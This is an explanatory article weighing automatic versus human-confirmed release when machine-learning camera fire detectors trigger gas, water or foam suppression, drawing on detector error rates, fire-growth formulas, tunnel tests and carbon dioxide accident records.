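# Automatic release or human confirmation for machine-learning fire alarms that trigger suppression systems

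## How a fire alarm leads to a discharge

A fire suppression system puts water, gas or foam on a fire through fixed pipes and nozzles. Some systems respond directly to heat, while others need an electrical signal from a fire detection system. That signal can come from a machine-learning detector, whose decision rule a computer has fitted to example data. Most of these detectors are neural networks that analyze camera images. In an automatic release design, the detector starts the discharge with no human action, while in a human confirmation design nothing discharges until a person has judged the alarm real and acted. Automatic release saves time but turns some false alarms into discharges. Confirmation prevents some of those discharges, but it adds delay, and people wrongly dismiss some real fires.

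### From the sensor to the nozzle

One example is a data hall, a closed room with rows of server racks, smoke detectors and a few cameras at the ceiling, and a bank of gas cylinders next door. Late one night, a power supply overheats and its plastic casing starts to smoke. For the gas to put the fire out, a sensor has to detect the smoke or glow, a rule or person has to decide that the reading means fire, a valve has to open, and enough gas has to leave the nozzles.

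Detectors and release equipment are wired to a control panel. Johnson Controls, which manufactures fire equipment, describes systems in which the panel is programmed to respond to detector signals by operating electric actuators, which release dry chemical, water spray, foam, carbon dioxide or a clean agent (one of the gases that replaced halon). The panel's configuration therefore determines who or what may release the agent. On US military building projects, the designer has to write out that configuration. *Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2026), the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications template for gas systems on those projects, normally requires the drawings to include a matrix, with inputs such as detectors and manual stations on one axis and outputs such as door releases and sounders on the other. An engineer who connects a camera to the panel in the data hall adds a row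 to that matrix, and allows automatic release by marking the cell where the row meets the column for the gas.

In the sprinkler valve that PHCPPros' *Specifying Preaction Systems* describes, the panel's signal opens only a small solenoid valve, which takes pressure off a diaphragm and so releases the main valve. The panel in that example sends its signal only after at least one detector in each of two zones has responded. Fire engineers call this cross-zoning or coincidence detection.

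People can also control the release. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications template includes manual release stations, a keyed override, "dead-man" abort stations that hold the gas back only while someone keeps pressing, and separate warning signals before and during the discharge. The US regulator, the NRC, advises in its fire protection guide for nuclear power plants that automatic carbon dioxide systems have an alarm and a delay before discharge so that people can get out, since the gas can kill them. Such a delay also allows time for a veto, a person's power to stop or hold an automatic release within a set time. If nobody uses the veto, the discharge goes ahead.

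Detection, decision and action each take time, and their total is the required time. The available time is how long the fire takes to cause the damage that the system should prevent. A design works only if the required time is shorter than the available time.

### Which systems wait for a signal

The choice between automatic release and human confirmation does not arise with ordinary sprinklers, the most familiar suppression system, because each head is both detector and valve. A glass bulb or metal link in the head gives way at a set temperature and lets the water out, according to NFSA, the American sprinkler trade association. City of Charleston's *How Fire Sprinklers Work* gives that temperature as 135 to 165°F (57 to 74°C) and adds that neither smoke nor a smoke alarm can open a head. In a home, only the head closest to the fire opens, according to U.S. Fire Administration's *Home Fire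 Sprinklers Activate Individually*. The drawback for a data hall is that a power supply can smoulder for a long time before the air at the ceiling gets that hot.

The choice between automatic release and human confirmation arises for suppression systems that a signal sets off. A deluge system has open nozzles on empty pipes, with a valve holding back the water. When a detection system or a person opens the valve, water flows from every nozzle at once. FM Approvals' *Deluge and Preaction Systems* explains that this suits hazards that need a lot of water over a large area at the same time. Total flooding fills a room with extinguishing gas. The room has to hold the gas, so the NRC calls for control of the ventilation dampers and either sealed openings or extra gas to make up for leaks. Foam systems are used mainly on burning liquids. An aimed water monitor is a steerable nozzle that throws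 a jet at one spot, so the fire must be located as well as detected, and a camera can do both.

Pre-action sprinklers have heat-sensitive heads like ordinary sprinklers, but their pipes stay dry until a separate detection signal opens a valve. Johnson Controls describes two events that must both happen before water reaches the room: detection opens the valve and fills the pipes, and then heat opens a head. In a double-interlock version, the valve stays shut until the detectors have responded and a head has opened. In *Single, Double & Non-Interlock Pre-Action Systems* (2025), the San Francisco Fire Department accepts double interlock for deep-freeze stores, where water in the pipes could freeze within minutes. For server rooms in buildings that require ordinary wet-pipe sprinklers, it approves only single interlock.

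The consequences of a detection error depend on the suppression system. With single-interlock pre-action sprinklers, a false alarm (an alarm when no fire needs suppression) fills some pipes, which someone then has to drain. With gas, deluge, foam or a monitor, the same false alarm leads directly to an unneeded discharge, a release of the agent when no fire needs suppression. Whether a person should confirm the camera's alarm before the valve opens therefore matters much more with these systems. However, if the detectors miss a fire, the sprinkler heads in a single-interlock system can open while the pipes are empty.

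### How a camera picture becomes an alarm

The effect of a threshold is easiest to see in a detector that doesn't use machine learning. *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell, 2019) describes a first attempt that classified a video frame as fire if at least 1% of its pixels were flame-coloured. The percentage of flame-coloured pixels is the score, and 1% is the threshold. The rule caught 60% of the frames that showed fire and raised a false alarm on 3% of the frames that did not. According to the paper, a lower threshold would probably catch more fires but raise more false alarms. The rule cannot tell an orange jacket from a small flame if both fill the same share of the frame.

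Machine learning replaces the hand-written colour rule with one that a training program fits to thousands of labelled pictures. The usual type of model, an object detector, draws boxes around whatever resembles fire or smoke and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. An alarm is a single decision, so the system has to reduce these confidences to one score. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares three ways of doing this. The standard method takes the highest confidence in the picture. The second, noisy-OR, combines the confidences so that several weak boxes can produce a high score, so three boxes at 0.3 give 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The third takes the highest confidence but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the picture.

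Sandireddy ran two public detectors over 4,306 test pictures. With the highest-confidence rule, the results at two common thresholds were as follows.

| Detector | Threshold | Fire or smoke pictures missed | False alarms on harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.5 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| YOLOv8n | 0.25 | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| YOLOv5s | 0.25 | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Changing the threshold trades missed fires against false alarms, even though the detector itself stays the same, because fires and harmless objects can get similar scores. If a warm wall lamp and a faint plume of smoke both score 0.3, a threshold of 0.25 raises an alarm for both and a threshold of 0.5 for neither. The table also shows that a confidence of 0.5 does not mean a 50% probability of fire, and that its meaning varies between models. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed twice as many fires as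 YOLOv5s, which a buyer could not discover without labelled test pictures.

One can set the threshold from data instead. Sandireddy took *n* pictures of fire or smoke, sorted their scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 99 pictures and a target of 5%, *k* is 5. A new fire picture's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the sorted scores, so it falls below the fifth-lowest at most 5 times in 100. This holds only if new pictures resemble the old ones, so it can fail once someone moves the camera or changes the lighting.

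Lowering the target miss rate sharply raised the false alarm rate. At a 5% miss rate, the false alarm rate was between 1.2% and 3.0%, depending on the detector and the scoring rule. At a 1% miss rate, it was between 6.7% and 21.9%. Some of the fire and smoke pictures scored zero because the detector drew no box on them, and no useful threshold can recover those. The detectors were also worse at spotting smoke without flame, which matters for the smoking power supply. With the threshold set for a 5% miss rate overall, both missed more than 8% of the pictures that showed smoke without flame.

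These rates are all per picture. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 600 false alarms a day if frames were independent. They are not, since a lamp that causes a false alarm in one frame will cause another a second later. Many of Sandireddy's harmless pictures also show scenes that look like fire, so 600 is not a forecast for a quiet data hall. Even so, a detector makes so many decisions a day that a single frame should never be enough to trigger a discharge.

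Real systems check whether a detection persists. The system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) passes each detection box through a series of checks. The confidence must reach 0.40 for fire or 0.55 for smoke, where the threshold is higher because clouds, steam and grey surfaces resemble smoke. The box must cover between 0.3% and 85% of the frame, have a plausible colour, and stay in roughly the same place over several consecutive frames. On 25 harmless video clips, the raw detector gave a false alarm on 13 and the full chain on 1. The raw detector caught all 24 fire clips and the full chain caught 23. The test was small, so the full chain's true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 20%.

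Waiting for several frames adds to the required time, and the size check discards small fires. In a 1920 by 1080 picture, 0.3% is a patch about 79 pixels square, and a burning power supply at the far end of the hall may appear smaller than that. Sandireddy found that discarding even smaller boxes more than doubled the false alarm rate at the 1% target, because the threshold then had to be lowered almost to zero to catch the distant fires.

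### Four outcomes and a person's part in them

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether there is a fire that needs suppression and whether the suppression agent discharges. A person can make any of them better or worse.

| Outcome | How a person can remove an error | How a person can add one |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, discharge (correct) | Releases by hand before a slow detector responds | Confirms a real alarm after the damage is done |
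| Fire, no discharge (failure) | Sees a fire that the detector missed and releases by hand | Rejects, ignores or never hears a real alarm, or holds the abort button |
| No fire, discharge (unneeded discharge) | Rejects the false alarm or uses a veto | Confirms the false alarm |
| No fire, no discharge (correct) | Shields a lamp that would have fooled the camera | Works the manual release by mistake with no alarm sounding |

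A detector misses a real fire if it gives no alarm or gives one too late. Let *m* be the share of real fires it misses. Under automatic release, the suppression agent discharges for 1 − *m* of real fires and for every false alarm. If a person must confirm each alarm, let *c* be the chance that they release the agent in time after a real alarm, and *w* the chance that they release it after a false one. The agent then discharges for (1 − *m*)*c* of real fires and for a share *w* of false alarms. Because *c* and *w* are at most 1, confirmation can reduce unneeded discharges but cannot increase the number of fires that get the agent. Increasing that number requires a separate manual release, used by someone who notices the fire independently.

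As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 4 fires in 100, and the person releases the agent in time after 95% of real alarms and also releases it after 10% of false ones. Compared with automatic release, human confirmation then reduces discharges from 96 to about 91 per 100 fires, and from 100 to 10 per 100 false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how often real fires occur compared with false alarms (the base rate), and on how serious each kind of error is in that room.

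If the guard has left the desk, *c* drops to zero under human confirmation, so the system releases no gas and a fire in the data hall keeps burning. Under automatic release with a veto, the system releases the gas on schedule, whether a fire or a wall lamp set off the alarm.

### Four positions on the release decision

Advocates of automatic release want the machine-learning detector to open the valve by itself, because a fire grows while people deliberate. Those who favor human confirmation want the valve kept shut until a person has judged the alarm real and acted, because a discharge can wreck equipment or kill someone even when there is no fire. A compromise is to release automatically, but only after a fixed delay, after a second detector has also detected a fire, or after a person has had the chance to veto the release. Those most cautious about the technology would keep machine learning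 advisory, so that an alarm from the camera could prompt a guard to check the data hall, but only conventional detectors or a person could release the gas.

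## The case for automatic release

Advocates of automatic release argue that a small fire is easier to put out than a large one, so every real fire becomes harder to suppress while a person checks the alarm. In some accidents, nobody released the system at all. Advocates accept that some discharges will be unnecessary, but argue that an owner can estimate in advance the cost of a soaked floor or an empty gas cylinder, whereas a fire that outgrows the suppression system can destroy the building.

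### How fast a fire grows

Engineers measure the size of a fire by its heat output in kilowatts. To estimate how that output rises, they assume a standard curve, the design fire:

Q = αt²

Here Q is the heat output in kW, t is the time in seconds since a steady flame took hold, and α is a growth constant in kW/s². Time is squared because, when flame spreads outward at a steady speed over uniform fuel, the radius of the burning patch grows in proportion to time and its area in proportion to time squared. NRC's *NUREG-1805, Vol. 2*, a handbook for nuclear plant inspectors, lists four standard growth classes according to how long a fire takes to reach about 1,000 kW.

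A medium fire, with α = 0.0117, produces 0.0117 × 60², or about 42 kW, after 60 seconds, roughly as much as twenty household fan heaters. If the camera raises the alarm at that moment and a guard spends three minutes checking it, the fire is 240 seconds old when the valve opens. It then produces about 674 kW, sixteen times as much, because it is four times as old and its output grows with the square of its age.

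In general, a delay of *d* seconds after an alarm at time *t* multiplies the fire's size by (1 + *d*/*t*)². The same delay therefore enlarges a fast fire by a larger factor, because a fast fire reaches a detectable size sooner. The table applies the formula to a detector that responds at 42 kW.

| Growth class | α (kW/s²) | Time to about 1,000 kW | Time to 42 kW | Output after a three-minute check | Growth during the check |
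|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.0029 | 600 s | 120 s | about 260 kW | 6 times |
| Medium | 0.0117 | 300 s | 60 s | about 674 kW | 16 times |
| Fast | 0.0469 | 150 s | 30 s | about 2,070 kW | 49 times |
| Ultra-fast | 0.1876 | 75 s | 15 s | about 7,130 kW | 169 times |

Most of the warehouse goods in the NRC handbook are in the fast or ultra-fast classes. A 1.5-metre stack of wooden pallets reaches about 1,000 kW in 90 to 190 seconds, and a somewhat taller stack of polyethylene pallets does so in 30 to 55 seconds. A fire in such a warehouse could pass 1,000 kW before the guard finished checking.

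An opponent can use the same formula. If the camera detects a medium fire at 60 seconds and a conventional detector would have needed 240, a three-minute check uses up the camera's head start but leaves the owner no worse off than before buying it. Advocates therefore have to show that releasing water three minutes earlier is worth more than having that time to check the alarm.

The formula leaves out the incubation period before a steady flame takes hold. In one set of tests in the handbook, stacked pallets burned for about 120 seconds before they began to follow the fast curve. In another, cardboard boxes lit with a ball of newspaper took a long time to catch and then followed the ultra-fast curve. A power supply smouldering in the data hall may take much longer to produce a steady flame, and the formula cannot predict when that will happen.

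The formula also has no upper limit. It puts a medium fire at about 150,000 kW after an hour, but a real fire would have run short of fuel or air long before then.

Electrical fires can grow much more slowly or much faster than the standard classes. The NRC's inspection manual models an electrical cabinet fire as growing with the square of time for 12 minutes, to a deliberately high peak of 170 kW. This gives an α of about 0.0003, so the fire would produce only about 19 kW after four minutes. It would still grow 16-fold during a three-minute check, but would end up smaller than the medium fire was when the alarm sounded. The manual models a high-energy arcing fault, a violent electrical discharge inside switchgear, as a fire that starts at its peak, so neither automatic nor human-controlled release can come before the peak.

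Despite these limits, engineers rely on design fires. *C Protection from Fire Verification Method C/VM2* (Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, 2025), a New Zealand method for showing that a building meets the fire code, requires engineers to use design fires when calculating whether people can get out before smoke or heat overcomes them.

### Fires too fast for a person

Nobody disputes automatic release in places where no person could act in time, such as the inside of a dryer, duct or silo, where dust or gas can explode. FM Approvals' *Revised Explosion Standard* describes the usual protection, in which a sensor detects a flame or a rise in pressure and a control unit then fires suppressant into the vessel from pressurized bottles.

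The pressure wave of a dust explosion gives earlier warning than the flame. According to Power Magazine, the wave travels at about 330 metres per second and the flame at about 10, so the wave crosses a vessel two metres wide in about 6 milliseconds and the flame in about 200. The magazine reports that detection occurs about 20 milliseconds after the spark. CV Technology, which sells explosion suppression systems, claims that its own system has suppressant in the vessel by 40 milliseconds and has stopped the explosion by 60.

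Outsiders cannot easily check such claims because manufacturers keep their design models secret, according to *A New Methodology to Evaluate System-Level Performance of Explosion Suppression Systems*. Published tests do support the basic argument for speed. In *Performance of Selected Agents in Suppressing Explosions of Near-Stoichiometric Methane-Air Mixtures*, Tamanini, Chaffee and Jambor exploded methane in a closed 2.5-cubic-metre vessel at an insurer's research laboratory and varied the pressure at which the system released 3 kg of sodium bicarbonate powder into the vessel.

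| Gas in the vessel | Pressure rise that triggered release | Highest pressure rise |
|---|---|---|
| Stirred by fans | No suppression | up to 7.3 bar |
| Stirred by fans | 0.07 bar | 0.50 bar |
| Stirred by fans | 0.21 bar | 2.3 bar |
| Still | 0.21 to 0.55 bar | 0.47 to 0.84 bar |

In the stirred gas, where the flame spreads faster, raising the trigger setting was enough to make suppression fail. In still gas, an even higher setting did little harm. The lowest setting leaves less margin for harmless changes in pressure, so it would presumably cause more false releases. Early release achieved little when the agent was unsuitable. Cold water failed in every test except two at the lowest setting, and adding carbon dioxide to it produced only one success, which the researchers could not repeat.

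The other standard example is the crew compartment of an armoured vehicle, where a projectile that pierces the fuel tank can fill the compartment with burning fuel. *Fire Extinguishing Agents for Protection of Occupied Spaces in Military Ground Vehicles* (Hodges and McCormick, 2010) reports 157 live fires in a closed steel box of about 7 cubic metres. An infrared sensor opened the extinguisher valves about 40 milliseconds after the first sign of fire, and in the fastest runs the fire was out in under 200 milliseconds. Only 45% of the runs met the Army's criteria for protecting the crew, but the researchers had deliberately used quantities small enough to fail about half the time, so that they could compare agents. The 45% figure therefore does not measure how well the systems in service work.

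Speed can also make the agent less harmful. McCormick and Clauson describe an earlier Army programme in *Crew Compartment Halon Replacement Program for Automatic Fire Extinguishing Systems (AFES)*. About ten pounds of halon from three poorly placed bottles took roughly a second to put out a fuel fire, and hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas that forms when halon meets flame, peaked at 10,300 parts per million. The same weight from four better-placed bottles put the fire out in about a quarter of a second, and the peak fell to 1,300.

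Fire suppression systems in explosives factories must release water within a fixed time. Hosch (2018), writing for a detector manufacturer in *Ultra-High-Speed Optical Flame Detection and Releasing System Solutions for the Munitions Industry*, cites NFPA 15, the US standard for water spray systems. In an ultra-high-speed system, water must flow from the nozzle within 100 milliseconds of the flame appearing at the detector. The limit for a high-speed system is 500 milliseconds.

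These systems show that automatic release can be the right design, but they are weak evidence for letting a camera control the valve, because they respond to pressure or to infrared or ultraviolet light. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second needs 100 milliseconds to collect three, so a detector that waits for three matching frames would use up the whole ultra-high-speed allowance before the valve began to move. Camera detectors that wait for several frames are therefore too slow for the fires where human confirmation is most clearly impractical.

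### Early and late release in tunnel tests

The disputed cases are fires that develop over seconds or minutes, when a person may or may not act in time. Tunnel tests give the most direct evidence. Singapore's Land Transport Authority burned mock lorry loads in a test tunnel in northern Spain and varied when the deluge system started. Tunnels and Tunnelling reported the main results. Each load was 228 pallets, about a fifth of them plastic, and air blew through the tunnel at about 3 metres per second.

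| Start of the deluge | Peak heat output |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 27 to 44 MW |
| 8 minutes | 97 MW |
| Never | 150 MW |

Waiting four more minutes therefore made the peak two to four times as large. This strongly supports early release, although the researchers reported only one figure for the late start. They also varied the nozzles and the amount of water, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

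Other tests in the same tunnel suggest that a longer wait is sometimes acceptable. A German research programme, SOLIT2, used high-pressure water mist, whose droplets are much finer than a deluge's. Mist that started seven minutes after ignition still held a lorry fire to 30 MW or less. The mock lorry was made of wooden pallets, so the fuel may partly explain why the late start succeeded. The published reports omit how much water the system used, for commercial reasons, which rules out a fair comparison with the Singapore tests. Even so, seven minutes would be enough for an operator to check a camera picture and press a button.

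Suppression can fail altogether if the water is released too late. In its review of tunnel fires, the National Academies calls for detection while the fire is still at about 1 to 5 MW. If the fire is detected only after rapid growth has begun, it will probably be too large for the water to control. Water released late onto a large fire also produces large volumes of hot steam, which can be as dangerous to people as the smoke.

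The same review complicates the claim that small fires are easier to suppress. In UPTUN, a European programme of tunnel fire tests, water mist had only a minor effect on fires of 5 MW or less but cut the heat output of fires of 20 MW and above by up to 80%. Very early release may achieve less than the growth formula suggests, because the formula does not account for how well the agent works on the fire. Waiting for a larger fire is not necessarily better, though, since a 20 MW fire cut by 80% still produces 4 MW.

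Petrol fires are a more serious exception. In the Ofenegg Tunnel tests of 1965, sprinklers that started immediately after ignition cooled the tunnel and appeared to put out a 1,000-litre pool of burning petrol within ten minutes. But petrol vapour kept filling the tunnel and exploded in the nineteenth minute, injuring three technicians.

### Cameras that open the valve

Companies have begun to sell the kind of system that advocates want, in which a camera detects a fire and suppression starts without waiting for a person. In July 2026, Wildfire Pro Shop (2026) announced a service for homes and businesses that uses cameras with AI detection to watch the edge of a property. When the cameras detect a fire, the system can operate a switch box that sends fire retardant from an on-site tank through sprinklers. The company planned its first installations for August, at a lumber business and at a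 site called Grizzly Ranch. Its announcement gives no detection rate, false alarm rate or test result, so it is not evidence that the system works.

*Design and Validation of an Edge-AI Fire Safety System with SmartThings Integration* (2025) describes a research prototype, a ceiling unit that runs a neural network on its own processor, aims a rotating nozzle and releases a clean agent automatically. It keeps discharging until its sensors indicate that the fire is out. In the developers' trials, the unit detected fires after 5.8 seconds on average and put them out within 13.2 seconds. It gave no false alarms in simulations without a fire, and it kept working when the developers cut its connection to the cloud.

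Those times are impressive compared with a three-minute check, but they come from the developers' own tests. The training data sensibly included aerosol sprays, vaping and cooking fumes, but a real building has many other sources of false alarms. The results also don't clearly show what a camera can do alone. The paper describes the input as video in some places and as smoke and heat readings in others, and it states that the unit confirms a fire only when both smoke and heat are present. That rule may account for much of the good false-alarm result.

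A buyer would learn more from tests by an outside laboratory that checked the whole system, from flame to discharge, and then counted its false alarms over months in an ordinary building. Neither the announcement nor the prototype's trials provide that evidence.

### Where the argument holds

The case for automatic release holds only if the fire develops faster than a person can respond, the detector is right often enough, and the harm from releasing the agent by mistake is tolerable.

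The speed of automatic release matters most in a warehouse with plastic pallets, where a fire could grow to full size during a three-minute check. It matters much less in the data hall. If a burning power supply behaves like the NRC's electrical cabinet, the fire would be about 19 kW after a guard's three-minute check, and a smouldering power supply may allow even more time. This assumes the guard is at the desk and decides correctly.

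The rarer fires are, the more reliable the detector must be. Suppose a room has one real fire in 20 years and its camera gives one false alarm a year. Automatic release then causes 20 unneeded discharges for each fire. If a guard would have rejected all 20, automatic release is worthwhile only when the guard's delay would add more to the fire loss than 20 discharges cost. That could be true of a chemical store but is unlikely for a room of replaceable servers. Automatic release is often clearly worthwhile for explosion suppression, because an explosion can wreck the plant and kill people nearby, while a false discharge mostly means cleaning powder out of a vessel.

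According to Hodges and McCormick, the Army allows automatic discharge onto a vehicle's crew only if the agent stays at or below the lowest concentration known to cause harm and oxygen stays at or above 16%. This does not justify automatically releasing carbon dioxide into a room where someone may still be inside, because the gas can kill.

Even water can be dangerous when released onto moving traffic. The National Academies review warns that an unexpected discharge can startle drivers, make the road slippery and cause panic in an underwater tunnel, where people may think the roof has failed. In May 2005, a sprinkler system in a Boston road tunnel ran for 45 minutes with no fire, and the cause remained unconfirmed. A false discharge in the Tyne Tunnel in England led Tunnels and Tunnelling to warn that suppression systems are "no panacea", although the magazine considered their benefits clear.

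An unneeded discharge can also leave a site without protection. The wildfire system draws on a single tank, and the data hall on one bank of cylinders. If a wall lamp triggers a discharge that empties either of them, there may be no agent left for a real fire the next day. An owner who chooses automatic release therefore needs a reserve supply or a quick refill, and has to include that in the cost of each false alarm.

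## The case for human confirmation before release

Advocates of human confirmation argue that a release can be delayed but not undone. A guard who spends a minute checking an alarm can still release the gas afterwards, though any fire will be larger by then. If a camera in the data hall misclassifies a wall lamp as fire while a technician is behind a rack, the discharge is the only danger in the room. Even when a power supply is smoking, a guard may be able to switch it off and carry it outside, which a detector wired only to a valve cannot do.

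### What a person can see and a detector cannot

A detector measures smoke, heat or light, but not who is in the room or what they are doing. EPA's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), a US government review of accidents with carbon dioxide systems, includes cases in which that information might have changed the outcome. At a Tennessee factory in 1993, workers were fitting ductwork to a paint spray booth when a nearby detector set off the system, and two people were hurt. Anyone who knew about the ductwork had reason to suspect that it had caused the alarm.

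Welding and other hot work can also set off false alarms. In 1981, during welding in the engine room of a dry-docked ship, the *SS Lash Atlantico*, the carbon dioxide system discharged and shut the compartment doors, and three workers died. The EPA's summary does not establish whether a detector reacted to the welding or somebody knocked a control, so having a person check the alarm might not have saved them.

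A discharge can be dangerous even when the fire is real. In 1991, a fire set off the system in an Alabama oil filtration building while a construction worker was inside, and the gas killed the worker. It also seeped into the basement of another building, where two more people passed out. Somebody who knew the building was occupied could have held the gas back until everyone was out, although the fire would have kept growing.

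Detectors can also report the wrong location for a real fire. The National Academies' *Tunnel Fire Detection and Warning Systems* explains that infrared flame detectors have such a long range along a road tunnel that several of them can respond to one fire. Air moving through the tunnel also carries heat away from the burning vehicle. An automatic system could therefore open the nozzles over the wrong stretch of road, a mistake that an operator with a camera might catch.

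### How each agent does harm

Carbon dioxide is the most dangerous of the common agents because the concentration that puts out a fire also kills people. According to the EPA, total flooding systems are designed for at least 34% carbon dioxide. Above 17%, a person loses control of their movements, falls unconscious and dies, all within a minute of first breathing the gas. Even 7 to 10% can make someone unconscious within a few minutes.

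The danger lasts after the discharge and spreads beyond the room. Carbon dioxide is invisible, and because it is heavier than air, it collects in pits, basements and tunnels. In 1990, a small fire triggered the suppression system at a West Virginia aluminium works. Six hours later, two security guards died in a basement where they had gone to reset the system, having left their breathing apparatus in their vehicle.

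A discharge can even start a fire. Canadian Biomass, a trade magazine, describes explosions in which investigators concluded that static electricity from escaping carbon dioxide had ignited flammable vapour. The worst may have been a 1954 explosion at a US Air Force fuel tank that killed 37 people.

Inert gases such as nitrogen and argon are much less toxic, but the noise of their discharge can vibrate hard disks enough to interrupt or damage them. A false alarm in the data hall could therefore destroy some of the data the system is meant to protect.

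Water can short-circuit live equipment. WECC, which oversees the reliability of the power grid in western North America, warns owners of battery plants that water-based systems can damage energized equipment and may make a chemical fire worse. High-expansion foam can fill an aircraft hangar to above head height, and someone caught in it cannot see the exit and may breathe the foam in.

The case for human confirmation is strongest for carbon dioxide and high-expansion foam systems in rooms where people work, and weakest for single-interlock pre-action sprinklers, where a false alarm normally only fills the pipes with water.

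### What set off the recorded discharges

Human confirmation can prevent only the discharges that begin with an alarm, so the causes of past accidents matter as much as the harm. The EPA found 62 incidents worldwide in which carbon dioxide systems killed a total of 119 people and injured 152. It could classify the cause of 35 incidents, nearly all of which happened after 1975.

| What set off the release | Incidents |
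|---|---|
| Maintenance or repair of the carbon dioxide system | 9 |
| Maintenance or other work nearby | 8 |
| Intended release during a fire | 5 |
| Testing or training | 4 |
| False alarm | 3 |
| Accidental release during a fire | 2 |
| Faulty installation or component | 2 |
| Operator error | 2 |

The 17 maintenance incidents killed 27 people. In one, a sailor working on an overhead light lost his footing and stepped on the activation valve. The classification omits more than a dozen other maintenance discharges, most of them in Japan, that the EPA lists in its appendix. The problem continued after the review. WorkBoat's *Coast Guard issues safety alert engine room C02 systems* reports a US Coast Guard warning that releases and leaks from these systems have killed crew, technicians and inspectors.

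False alarms did far less harm in this record, killing one person and injuring 19. In an Arizona press room in 1987, a false alarm released the gas and a shut-off valve malfunctioned. Someone opened a door to air the room, and the gas spread across the hall to the fire brigade's room, where it injured 15 people. On a New York power barge in 1996, a false alarm tripped the system, and the gas probably overcame a worker who was resetting a valve. In the third case, in Japan, a person responding to a false alarm mistakenly released the gas by hand, so requiring human confirmation would not have prevented the discharge.

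Only the Arizona and New York discharges, and the one beside the Tennessee spray booth, clearly fit the argument for checking an alarm first. The number of such discharges must be higher, since the EPA counted only those that hurt someone. Its figures would omit a false alarm that emptied the cylinders into an unoccupied room, or one in which the warning sounded and everyone got out.

The review also covers accidents at two nuclear plants. At Hope Creek in New Jersey in 1985, workers were cleaning corridor walls with air and water guns when moisture got into a control panel and shorted it. The system released ten tons of carbon dioxide, the warning bell and light failed, and 23 people were injured. At Surry in Virginia the next year, water from a broken pipe damaged the control panels and released both carbon dioxide and halon. Four people died in the wider accident, but the EPA could not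 tell whether the gases had contributed. Water in a panel started both discharges, so checking an alarm would not have prevented either. In Generic Issue 57, the NRC has examined the broader risk that suppression systems can disable equipment a plant needs for safety.

#### The Idaho laboratory, 1998

On 28 July 1998, thirteen workers at a federal laboratory in Idaho were opening circuit breakers before electrical maintenance when carbon dioxide flooded the building. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998), no warning sounded, and within seconds nobody could see. The carbon dioxide concentration reached about 50%. Eight workers groped their way out past obstacles, including a breaker in the aisle. Five collapsed inside, and one of them died.

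Before the job, an operator asked whether the electric control heads needed to come off the cylinders, which would have physically isolated the gas. He was told that disabling the system at the fire panel would be enough.

The investigators suspected an electrical disturbance but could not confirm it. The laboratory's contractor had the panel tested and reported in the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Supplemental Response to the Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1999) that a design defect could make the panel turn on its release circuits without sounding the warning alarm when it lost mains power. The panel had passed the tests of two approval bodies and had lost mains power ten times in the previous 16 months without releasing any gas.

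No detector had raised an alarm, and nobody had requested a gas release. The defect would also have bypassed a confirmation button wired through the same panel. A physical lock on the gas supply would probably have saved the man who died. In their reports, the U.S. Department of Energy found that the rules required a lock, while the contractor argued that the rules did not apply to this work.

The worst recent accident of this kind also had a human cause, according to Russian investigators. They accused a crew member of setting off the 2008 release of extinguishing gas that killed 20 people on the Russian submarine *Nerpa* during sea trials. Requiring a person to confirm alarms does not stop someone from starting a discharge when there is no alarm.

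#### The Moss Landing battery plant, 2021

The accident that best supports human confirmation happened at the Moss Landing plant in California. According to the owner's findings, it damaged batteries but hurt nobody. The plant uses a pre-action water system. According to myMotherLode, the system is designed to release water into the pipes of one zone when smoke exceeds a certain level, and into a battery module only if that module is also too hot.

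In September 2021, a smoke detector at Vistra's battery plant responded to very low levels of smoke. Vistra (2022) concluded that the smoke had probably come from a failed bearing in an air handling unit. Energy-Storage.news' *Batteries not cause of overheating or smoke* adds that the detector had triggered below its intended threshold, probably because of a programming error. Water filled the suppression pipes, and a small number of failed couplings sprayed it onto the battery racks. The wet batteries overheated and gave off smoke, which released more water. Monterey County Now's *Smoke Alarmed* reports damage to roughly 7,000 of about 100,000 modules.

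A guard required to check before the pipes filled might have found the bearing, and the racks would have stayed dry. Confirmation would have been less useful a few minutes later, because by then the batteries really were smoking and most people would have approved more water. Sound couplings or a correctly programmed detector would also have prevented the damage without adding any delay.

The following February, leaking hoses wetted the racks in another part of the plant, and early signs pointed to the same weakness, according to Energy-Storage.news' *World’s biggest lithium battery storage facility now completely offline after weekend incident*. S&P Global reported that a fire in January 2025 destroyed roughly 80% of the batteries in one phase of the plant, along with the building that housed them. Releasing water earlier might not have saved them, but the loss was many times larger than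 that from the unneeded discharge in 2021. An owner who adds a human check to prevent unneeded discharges has to be sure that it would not delay the response to a real fire.

### Ships and tunnels where people decide

International shipping rules already require a person to release the gas. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, forbids automatic release of extinguishing gas except from systems that protect a single piece of equipment. The EPA describes the usual procedure for a fire in a large engine room:

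1. The crew leave and raise the alarm.
2. They shut off the fuel, close the vents and doors, and count heads.
3. The master or chief engineer gives permission to release the gas.
4. Someone operates two separate controls, and an alarm sounds in the engine room, typically for three minutes, before the gas enters.

The head count checks whether anyone is still inside, which the detector cannot assess. Closing the vents also limits the fire's air supply, so the fire should do less damage during the delay before release than it would in an open warehouse.

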